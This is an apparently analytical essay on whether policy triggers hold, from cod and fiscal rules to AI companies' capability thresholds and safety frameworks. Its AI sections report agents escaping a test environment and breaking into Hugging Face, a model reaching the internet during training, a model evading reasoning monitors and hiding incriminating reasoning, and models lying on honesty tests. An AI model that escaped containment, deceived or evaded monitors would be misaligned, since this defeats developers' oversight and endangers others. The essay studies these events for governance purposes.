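A rough calculation for the cod rule shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose that, among voters who know about the promise and learn that the stock is below 100,000 tonnes, a fifth would turn against a minister who kept the fishery open. If one voter in ten knows about the promise and half of those hear about the stock, the minister loses 1 per cent of the vote. Crews, fish processors and their families might make up 3 per cent of voters, so keeping the fishery open is the safer choice. If six voters in ten know about the promise and eight in ten of those hear about the stock, the minister loses 9.6 per cent by keeping it open. The calculation assumes that voters still want the closure when it is due, which is what changed in the Syrian case.

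The balance also depends on who is organised. The people a fishery closure would hurt know they would be affected and have associations to represent them. An override would hurt people who will fish the same waters in ten years, among others, and many of them don't yet know they will be fishing there. In New York both sides could make their case, since the teachers' union wanted strict safety rules and parents wanted the schools open. In the Syrian case the people most at risk from an override could not vote in American elections.

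The fisheries ministry can give boat owners a reason to object if the minister keeps the fishery open when the rule requires closing it. For example, it could promise each owner a fixed share of the larger catches expected after the stock recovers, so that owners know what they would lose. The ministry should also announce the stock estimate on a fixed date each year, together with the threshold and the action due under the rule.

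Publicising a trigger widely can do harm if people can escape the response by acting early, as when daily figures helped investors decide when to withdraw from money market funds. Publicity also makes a justified override harder, as it did in New York. The ministry should therefore publicise the conditions for an exception along with the promise, so that if the survey net tears, people already know the rule allows for it.

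## Judging in advance whether a trigger will hold

Anyone judging a new trigger needs to know how often similar commitments have held, and why particular ones did. Fiscal rules have the longest statistical record, and fisheries have a shorter one.

### How often rules hold

*Numerical compliance with EU fiscal rules* (Larch and Santacroce, 2020) checks each EU country against four rules for every year from 1998 to 2019. The deficit rule limits the deficit to 3 per cent of GDP but allows a small breach lasting one year. The debt rule requires debt to be below 60 per cent of GDP, or the excess to shrink by a twentieth a year. The structural balance rule requires the deficit, adjusted for the state of the economy, to meet a medium-term target or fall by 0.5 per cent of GDP a year. The expenditure rule ties spending growth to the economy's long-run growth.

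| Share of cases in which countries complied | 1998–2007 | 2008–2011 | 2012–2019 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit rule | 67% | 33% | 77% | 64% |
| Debt rule | 80% | 59% | 61% | 69% |
| Structural balance rule | 43% | 34% | 56% | 46% |
| Expenditure rule | 31% | 40% | 52% | 40% |
| All four | 55% | 42% | 61% | 55% |

Luxembourg, Sweden, Denmark, Bulgaria, Finland, Ireland and Estonia complied with fiscal rules at least two-thirds of the time, while Portugal, Greece, Italy and France complied a third of the time or less. Compliance in good years was a poor predictor of compliance in bad ones. In 2007 more than 80 per cent of countries met the deficit and debt rules, mainly because a boom had raised their revenue, but very few had kept their spending growth in line with the economy's.

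Larch and Santacroce also score countries' compliance with a rule for years before it existed, which gives a rough idea of what the rule changed. Compliance with the expenditure rule, which dates from 2011, was 21 points higher in 2012–2019 than in 1998–2007. But compliance with the much older deficit rule also rose, by 10 points, so the new rule probably doesn't account for the whole increase. Since 2011 the EU has let countries miss the structural balance and expenditure rules by up to 0.5 per cent of GDP. The average shortfall among countries that broke these rules then settled at about 0.5 per cent, which suggests that governments treated the tolerance as the real limit.

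In a survey last winter, just over a quarter of national fiscal watchdogs thought their country was likely to respect its 2026 spending limit in full, according to the EU IFI Network's *European Fiscal Monitor* (2026).

None of these figures measures adherence. A country with debt of 20 per cent of GDP complies with a 60 per cent limit every year without having to act. The database also counts a government that used a lawful exception as non-compliant.

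*National numerical fiscal rules* (Reuter, 2015) comes closer to measuring adherence. In 11 EU countries between 1994 and 2012, governments kept to their own national rules in only about half of years. But after a breach, or a forecast of one, the deficit, debt or spending figure tended to move strongly back towards the limit. Some of that movement may be ordinary recovery from a bad year, but a government that breaks its rule may also be under more pressure to correct its budget than one that never had a rule.

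As with fiscal councils, selection makes it hard to tell whether rules cause better budgets. *Do fiscal rules constrain fiscal policy?* (Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter, 2018) combined 30 studies, which on the whole found that rules restrain budgets. The effect was weaker in studies that allowed for this selection. Journals also favoured positive results. In a 2016 version by Heinemann and colleagues, journal articles were more likely than working papers to report a significant restraining effect. Once the analysis allows for both problems, the effect is no longer statistically significant by the usual standard, so the studies leave open whether rules restrain budgets.

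The circumstances in which a rule is adopted may matter too. *Dynamic Fiscal Rules*, which covers 108 countries from 1984 to 2012, finds that a rule's effects grow over time in advanced economies and tend to fade where political institutions are weak. Rules that governments adopted in hard times, or while power was highly concentrated, often had weaker effects in the medium term.

### What predicts compliance

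Reuter's later working paper, *When and why do countries break their national fiscal rules?* (2017), compares the features of 51 national rules. In its data, governments stayed within debt limits in 88 per cent of years but within balanced-budget limits in 35 per cent. Debt changes slowly and tends to stay on the same side of its limit for years, so much of the compliance with debt limits probably occurred when debt was not close to the limit.

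Besides independent monitoring, real-time warnings of a likely breach were also associated with better compliance, with a 29-point higher chance after controlling for other features. Stronger legal status was associated with lower compliance in the full analysis. Governments kept to constitutional rules in 53 per cent of years and to rules in coalition agreements in 56 per cent. Reuter suggests that parties follow rules they wrote themselves more readily than rules they inherited. Compliance was 61 per cent where a breach brought automatic corrections or sanctions and 43 per cent where the rule set out no consequence, but that difference disappeared after controlling for the rules' other features. Media interest made no measurable difference.

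*Identifying management actions that promote sustainable fisheries* (Melnychuk, Kurota and colleagues, 2021) traced the management of 288 fish stocks around the world. The measure most like a trigger was the rebuilding plan, a closure or deep cut in catches that managers impose when a stock is depleted. In the paper's model, with all the other measures in place, fishing pressure fell by more than half in a plan's first year. This drop was smaller when the analysis gave more weight to valuable fisheries, which fits the idea that costly responses are harder to carry out.

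Of the 88 stocks that had been under a plan for at least five of the last ten years with data, 69 grew. For 14 of the other 19, the plan had failed to stop overfishing, so at least 16 per cent of the 88 stocks had a plan that did not achieve its basic purpose. The sample favours countries that can afford surveys and enforcement, and Melnychuk and colleagues could not correct for managers choosing when to impose a plan. Manal Nader, a Lebanese environmental scientist, told Nature Middle East (2021) that the findings apply less well to countries with weak management.

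### Five questions

A base rate of about half is a reasonable starting point for a fiscal rule and a cautious one elsewhere. To adjust it for a particular trigger, one can ask five questions, each with a yes that should favour adherence:

1. Early: was the response due before most of the harm it was meant to prevent?
2. Outside finding: did whoever made the determination have no reason to avoid the response, or no room to dispute the facts?
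3. Small loss: would the people who bore the response lose 5 per cent or less of the income, output or supply at stake?
4. Binding: did a law, a treaty or a regulator's rule require the response?
5. Visible: could outsiders tell at the time that the indicator had crossed the threshold, and what should follow?

The table applies them to 18 cases from earlier sections. "Held" means the people responsible carried out the response in full and on time, even if they abandoned the rule later. "Partial" means the response was late or incomplete, and "overridden" means it did not happen. The answers are one reading of the record, and a careful reader could answer several differently.

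| Case | Early | Outside finding | Small loss | Binding | Visible | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US budget cut, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held |
| US share-trading halts, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held |
| US doctors' fees, 2002 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Arizona's river water, 2022 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Held |
| German emergency brake, federal statute, 2021 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Held |
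| US bank capital rule, 2008–2010 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Held |
| US sanctions after nuclear tests, 1998 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Held |
| New York's schools, 2020 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Held |
| Austin's strictest COVID stage, 2020 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Held |
| US budget cut, 2013 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partial |
| UN sanctions on Iran, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partial |
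| German emergency brake, leaders' agreement, 2021 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Partial |
| Davis-Besse shutdown, 2001 | Yes | No | No | No | No | Partial |
| US budget cut, fiscal 1991 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Overridden |
| US pay-as-you-go cut, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Overridden |
| Baltic herring quotas for 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Overridden |
| US doctors' fees, 2010–2015 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Overridden |
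| EU deficit rule, France and Germany, 2003 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Overridden |

Two famous cases are missing. Nobody has shown that the early Pressler certifications on Pakistan were false, so it is unclear whether any response was due. President Obama's red line in Syria did not specify a response.

The number of yeses is a poor predictor of whether a trigger will hold. Both cases with five yeses held, as did three of the eight with four and four of the eight with three or fewer. All five overrides were of binding rules, which fits Reuter's finding on legal status, although only four triggers in the table were not binding.

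Cost predicts the outcome a little better. Three of the four cheap responses held, compared with six of the 14 expensive ones. But if the nine responses that held were scattered at random among the 18 cases, at least three of the four cheap ones would have held 29 per cent of the time. The 5 per cent line between cheap and expensive is also suspect, because anyone drawing it already knows the outcomes. Moving it to 10 per cent would reclassify the 2013 budget cut, which mostly happened, as cheap.

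### The cases that do not fit

For seven cases, the answer is yes to every question except whether the loss was small, yet these cases include all three outcomes. Congress let most of the 2013 cuts happen despite the losses they caused, while ministers broke the Baltic herring rule even though it was binding.

As with amending a law, whether a trigger held seems to depend on whether the people who wanted to avoid the response needed the consent of someone who didn't. In 2013 the two American parties could not agree on a replacement for the spending cuts. Arizona's farmers could not cancel the cuts to their river water, German states could not suspend a federal statute, and Iran's supporters could not win the vote they needed in the Security Council. By contrast, most of the ministers who set the Baltic quotas wanted fishing to continue, and Congress and the president both preferred to avoid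 the cuts due in 1990 and 2025.

The other two overrides also fit. Large majorities in Congress wanted to spare doctors, and in 2003 France and Germany could each vote on the other's case.

This sixth question deserves some scepticism because it came from the same cases it explains. It also helps identify when an override would be easy, but not whether one will happen. Officials in Austin and New York could have backed out on their own authority but acted on their triggers, though New York's mayor dropped his trigger within two weeks. In 1986 Congress could have let its budget cut lapse after the Supreme Court's ruling, but it voted to keep the cut.

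The five questions may be more useful for predicting how an override would happen. If people with a stake in the outcome decide whether the trigger has been met, those who want to avoid the response can dispute the finding, as the ministers did in 2003 when they judged that France and Germany had promised enough. If the finding is beyond dispute and the rule is binding, opponents are more likely to change the law or grant an exemption, as Congress did with the budget cuts and doctors' fees. Somebody assessing a trigger can then check the relevant weak point, such as the voting rule in the first case and how easily an amendment can pass in the second.

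### What the table cannot show

People tend to write about triggers that caused a dispute. Suppose officials carry out 80 of 100 triggers and override 20. If journalists and scholars describe half of the overrides but only a tenth of the triggers that held, readers learn about ten overrides and eight successes. The override rate then appears to be 56 per cent, although the true rate is 20 per cent. The table's rate of five in 18 should therefore not be read as an estimate of how often triggers fail. The cases' fame probably also explains why 16 of the 18 were visible, which leaves only two to compare them with.

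The cases are also not independent, because six are spending decisions by the United States Congress, which learned from each one how to escape the next trigger.

The favourable features also tend to occur together. All 14 binding triggers in the table were visible, and 13 had an outside finding, so the table cannot separate the effects of the three. Reuter's data have a milder version of this problem. Rules with a stronger legal basis tended to have more independent monitoring, which should help compliance, but also more escape clauses, which give governments more room to depart from the rule. A regression on 316 yearly observations can partly separate such features, but 18 cases are too few to do so.

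Triggers that have never fired are absent, as is the southern bluefin tuna rule, which would score well on most of the questions but has not yet been tested by a cut. For an untested trigger, the best evidence is what officials do as the indicator approaches the threshold. Publishing an unwelcome reading on time, drafting the order and setting aside money for the people it will hurt all suggest that they will act. The response is in more doubt if they start to question a measurement method they accepted the year before.

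## How capability triggers at AI companies have fared

AI companies published their first capability thresholds in 2023, when no model was close to them. Since 2025, several models have reached a threshold or come too close for the developer to rule it out. The companies have mostly added the safeguards they promised, but they have also rewritten the promises as models approached the stricter thresholds. Most of the longer delays had causes other than the thresholds.

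### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one of the more detailed company frameworks, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Staff run automated tests on each new model before release, and experts may follow with slower studies. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals.

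Each area has two thresholds. At "High", a model would make a known kind of catastrophe much more likely, for example by helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then add safeguards before release. At "Critical", a model would create a new kind of threat. For cyberattacks, that means finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carrying out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI must then apply safeguards during development too, and must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate ones.

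OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, decides whether a capability trigger has fired, using test scores and its judgement of how reliable they are. Senior management can accept or reject the group's advice on safeguards, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outside experts take part only if OpenAI asks them to. The company therefore rules on its own trigger, much as the president did under the Pressler amendment. In late July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed these risks and divided its work among other teams, according to *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report.

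The framework also has an escape clause. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also stay stricter than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The conditions are stricter than those of many escape clauses in public law, but no outsider checks whether OpenAI meets them, and the exception has no end date. OpenAI did not cite the clause when it released its first Critical model.

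Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, use similar systems. Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 applies to models that could substantially help people with basic technical knowledge make chemical or biological weapons. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" and puts an alert threshold below each one to give itself time to prepare.

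### The occasions so far

The table lists the main publicly known cases, leaving out later models that received the same treatment.

| Date | Model | Determination | Response | Delay or change of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Below ASL-3, after a late warning | Extra tests | Short delay to release |
| Spring 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Alert threshold for cyberattacks | More testing | None known |
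| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 not ruled out | ASL-3 safeguards | Anthropic had narrowed the security standard eight days earlier |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High in biology | High safeguards | None known |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert threshold for chemical and biological weapons | Extra safeguards | None known |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High in cyberattacks | High safeguards, though a watchdog disputes this | None known |
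| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Below the threshold for automating AI research, but hard to rule out | Published report on sabotage risks | Anthropic rewrote its policy two weeks later |
| August–September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cyberattacks | New controls and a restricted release | OpenAI paused some work and announced a new framework |

In the first case, Anthropic's safety staff warned the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing releases at the time, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at over $61 billion. He ordered more tests. After nearly a week, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

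Three months later Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the same threshold, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. They include classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model. But on 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic had changed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Until then the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic published the change, but it had relaxed a requirement just before having to meet it. Anthropic (2026) lists the change as a minor revision in its version history.

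In most of these cases the developer treated doubt as enough reason to act, which keeps arguments over uncertain tests from delaying the response. The safeguards were also affordable. Anthropic (2026) says it could apply the ASL-3 safeguards on its own at a reasonable cost, and credits its policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers. A threshold that makes a company prepare may cause no visible delay.

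### Anthropic removes its promise to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not provide the safeguards a model required. By early 2026 its models were approaching the threshold for being able to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. On 24 February version 3.0 of the policy removed the commitment to pause.

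Anthropic said its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but by the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and this had mostly not happened.

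The higher levels were also difficult to meet. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Version 3.0 instead separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. Most of the detailed plans are public goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress toward them. It must also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

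Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Time magazine that the change showed methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models' abilities. He also worried that without sharp thresholds, the danger could grow gradually and never cause alarm at any single moment. Ambiguous tests are a good reason to let an outside body decide whether a threshold has been crossed, or to set in advance how much doubt is enough to trigger the response, but neither requires giving up the response. Anthropic also changed the rule when the next threshold was close, which counts against it. In its favour, it explained its reasons at length and kept the old versions online, so anyone can see what it gave up.

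Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but does not oblige it to. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic said was meant to match the danger more closely.

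### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. Astra, a newer model still in development, was not involved. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests of Astra that it could not rule out Critical ability in cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this conclusion the next day, along with stricter isolation and monitoring. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

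OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. By then, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. These precautions were expensive, since the new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitored.

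OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running the browser. OpenAI also said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and released it on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this restriction would also prevent some legitimate security work.

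Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads "halt". Fortune (2026) says the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at Critical. Much of the work on Astra did stop, but some training and testing continued under the new controls. OpenAI can argue that it had to halt only until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it announced stricter controls within a day of its finding. However, the framework had never defined the Critical standard, so OpenAI had to write the requirements and judge whether it met them while the release of a valuable model was on hold. This is best classed as partial adherence.

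OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August. OpenAI does not appear to have published a finished replacement by the end of November. It has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next stage.

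OpenAI's monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, were also a weaker safeguard on Astra than on the previous model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information and sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. In other tests, Astra was more likely than the previous model to respect safety restrictions, so the overall effect on risk is hard to judge.

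### Thresholds, incidents and free choices

| Delay | Main cause | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release, February 2025 | Possible capability threshold | About a week of tests |
| General release of Claude Mythos, 2026 | Company's choice | About four months |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | Incident, perhaps with the Critical threshold | Two weeks |
| Astra work below the new security standard, from 7 August 2026 | Critical threshold | Varied by task |
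| Training and testing of OpenAI's top models, September 2026 | Incident | 11 days |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026 | Poor results in safety tests | Still held back on 18 November |
| Anthropic's next large training run, due in November 2026 | Company's choice | At least six weeks |
| General release of some newer Anthropic models, November 2026 | Company's choice | Until safeguards against misuse improve |

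A capability threshold was clearly the main cause of only two of these eight delays. Companies have more often delayed by free choice, and those delays have lasted longer. OpenAI attributed its two-week pause to both the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating in August, but in September it linked the pause to the break-in.

The break-in happened before OpenAI had designated any model as Critical. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A threshold offers little protection if the developer learns how capable a model is only after an accident.

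On 20 September, another OpenAI model exploited a faulty network setting during training and reached the internet. The new monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. This response was faster and broader than the response to Astra's rating, perhaps because nobody could dispute that the model had reached the internet.

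OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor model, in October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The problem was how the model behaved, whereas capability thresholds concern what a model can do.

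Anthropic's delays were voluntary. It held back Mythos, a model with unusually strong cyber abilities, from February to June 2026, and said in the model's safety documentation that its policy did not require the delay. In August it said that its most capable models needed no pause if the safeguards in its risk report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 30 November Amodei announced that early training of Anthropic's next model would start in January instead of November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he described the delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident. Anthropic is moving more than 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring work, and may extend the delay if progress is too slow, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model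 training by six weeks*.

Outsiders cannot easily check such a delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The post still accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

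### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of such a developer's annual revenue. The law doesn't prescribe any threshold or any response to crossing one, and a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

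The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can follow a code of practice, published in July 2025, which also calls for a framework that states acceptable levels of risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

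New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes duties similar to California's and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. OpenAI supported a 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers from liability for catastrophes they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published safety reports. Under a voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised internal controls and outside audits, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

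These laws may not cover the companies' most demanding promises. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, covers its duties under the California law and the EU code. Its promise to halt at Critical is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic likewise has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A regulator could therefore find that a company had followed its legal framework even if it had broken a stricter promise in another document.

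### Outside assessments

In 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent.

A numerical threshold can be precise and easy to check but still weak. In a framework published in August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sought to limit the risk of losing control of a model by requiring it to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. xAI later reported that Grok 4 lied 43 per cent of the time and one version of Grok 4.1 lied 49 per cent of the time, so both met the requirement.

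OpenAI's framework has the opposite problem, because it leaves much to judgement. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues analysed which actions its wording requires and which it merely allows, and concluded that *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025). AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the 2025 version clearly better than the previous one but "underspecified". It noted that the sections on safeguards give little detail on how sure OpenAI must be that they work.

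There is less evidence on compliance, and much of it comes from the companies. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so staff would not have to rush.

Outsiders have made more serious accusations. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking an international safety commitment by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety report. Google said it was keeping its commitments. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against misaligned behaviour that its framework required for a High cyber model, thereby breaking California's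 law. OpenAI replied that the framework required those protections only for models that could also act alone for long periods, but conceded its wording was ambiguous.

Better evidence may come from embedded evaluators, outsiders whose access to a company resembles an employee's. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They could check whether a training run started when the company said it did, and whether staff raised doubts about a determination before managers made it.

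## Writing a capability trigger for AI: what carries over

A capability trigger has the same parts as the cod rule, but a dangerous ability is harder to measure than a fish stock. Testers infer the ability from a limited number of attempts. They may fail to draw out everything a model can do, and they learn little from a test once every new model passes it. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of when developers are evaluating them, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

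The AI industry also differs from most of the earlier cases. Models improve quickly, and their developers hold most of the data about them. Only a few companies compete for the lead, so each has a good idea of what it would lose by delaying. Some harms are irreversible, because a company cannot recall a stolen copy of a model even if it withdraws the model from its own servers.

### The design choices in turn

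The case for early indicators also applies to AI, and is stronger there. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months, and that testing, ruling on the results and building safeguards take five months. The ability grows by a factor of 2^(5/4), or about 2.4, in that time, so by the lag formula the threshold should be about 42 per cent of the tolerable level. If a slow laboratory study extends the delay to a year, the threshold falls to an eighth of that level. If the safeguards are ready in advance and the delay is only two months, the threshold can be about 71 per cent.

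The formula needs adjusting because an epidemic grows every day, while AI capability grows mostly when a new model arrives. If a model twice as capable will arrive before the safeguards do, the trigger has to fire when the current model reaches half the tolerable level.

The cost-loss rule for setting thresholds carries over to AI with changes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a delay costs $2 billion and would prevent a loss of $200 billion, a 1 per cent chance of that loss justifies the delay. But nobody can measure such a small chance directly, and even measuring a model's success rate at one task takes many attempts. If a model fails all 60 attempts, its true success rate could still be about 5 per cent. Testers need about 300 attempts,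 all failures, to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, and that assumes the model performed as well as it could. The trigger should therefore fire when testers cannot rule out a dangerous ability, as most developers have already accepted.

Having an outsider determine whether a trigger has been met is at least as important for AI as for fisheries, but the outsider needs access to the developer's data. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Unless their findings require a response, evaluators may achieve as little as the bank supervisors' watch list did. Evaluators also need a legal right to information. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that companies promised evaluators full employee-like access but have not given it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

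The defences against gaming also carry over, including a freeze on favourable changes to the measure near the threshold. Developers could train a model on tasks that resemble the test, so the evaluator should keep the test secret. A developer that expects an unwelcome finding could also rush to release its model before the evaluator rules, much as investors left money market funds before they could be locked in. To prevent this, the model should stay restricted until then.

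Limits on access can be applied in steps, since a company can offer a model to a few testers before selling it to everyone. This approach fails once someone has stolen or published the model, so the important steps have to come before release. A statute can set the duty to respond, but an agency should be able to update the tests within months. Escape clauses should allow much shorter exceptions than in fisheries, because a one-year exception would cover three doublings in ability, or an eightfold increase.

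Enforcement by rivals mostly does not carry over to AI. The tuna commission's other members gained from punishing Japan, but an AI company that stops work because a rival broke a promise only falls behind. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed "coordinated pausing", under which all the companies would pause the relevant work if one of them failed a safety test, and resume once they had adequate safeguards. This removes the advantage of continuing while a rival stops, but gives a company that dislikes pausing a reason to test less thoroughly. An agreement among competitors to hold back may also break competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support.

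Publicity carries over only weakly to AI, because few voters can judge whether a model has crossed a technical threshold. Skilled staff may be a better audience. Amodei says that once a few recruits tell a rival company they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, the rival almost always becomes more interested in that practice. This is his own account, and it suggests more clearly that good practice helps a company recruit than that overriding a trigger would hurt it.

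### The proposals of late 2026

On 18 November, Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knew what slowing AI to a manageable pace would mean in practice. Within two weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had both made more specific proposals.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested basing shared limits on how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its log-perplexity, or loss, on N tokens it has not seen before is

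loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics, according to The Vanguard USA. Assuming natural logarithms, the model's typical probability for the correct token rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further major abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers commit to staying above an agreed loss until they can monitor models better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he set no first limit or date.

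The measure is useful as an early indicator because a developer can read it while a model is still training and without knowing which danger to look for. But it would have missed much of the recent progress. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The later model was far more capable, mainly because of training after pretraining and longer reasoning before answering. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki himself lists the failure to capture such gains as a weakness, along with the difficulty of comparing companies that use different data.

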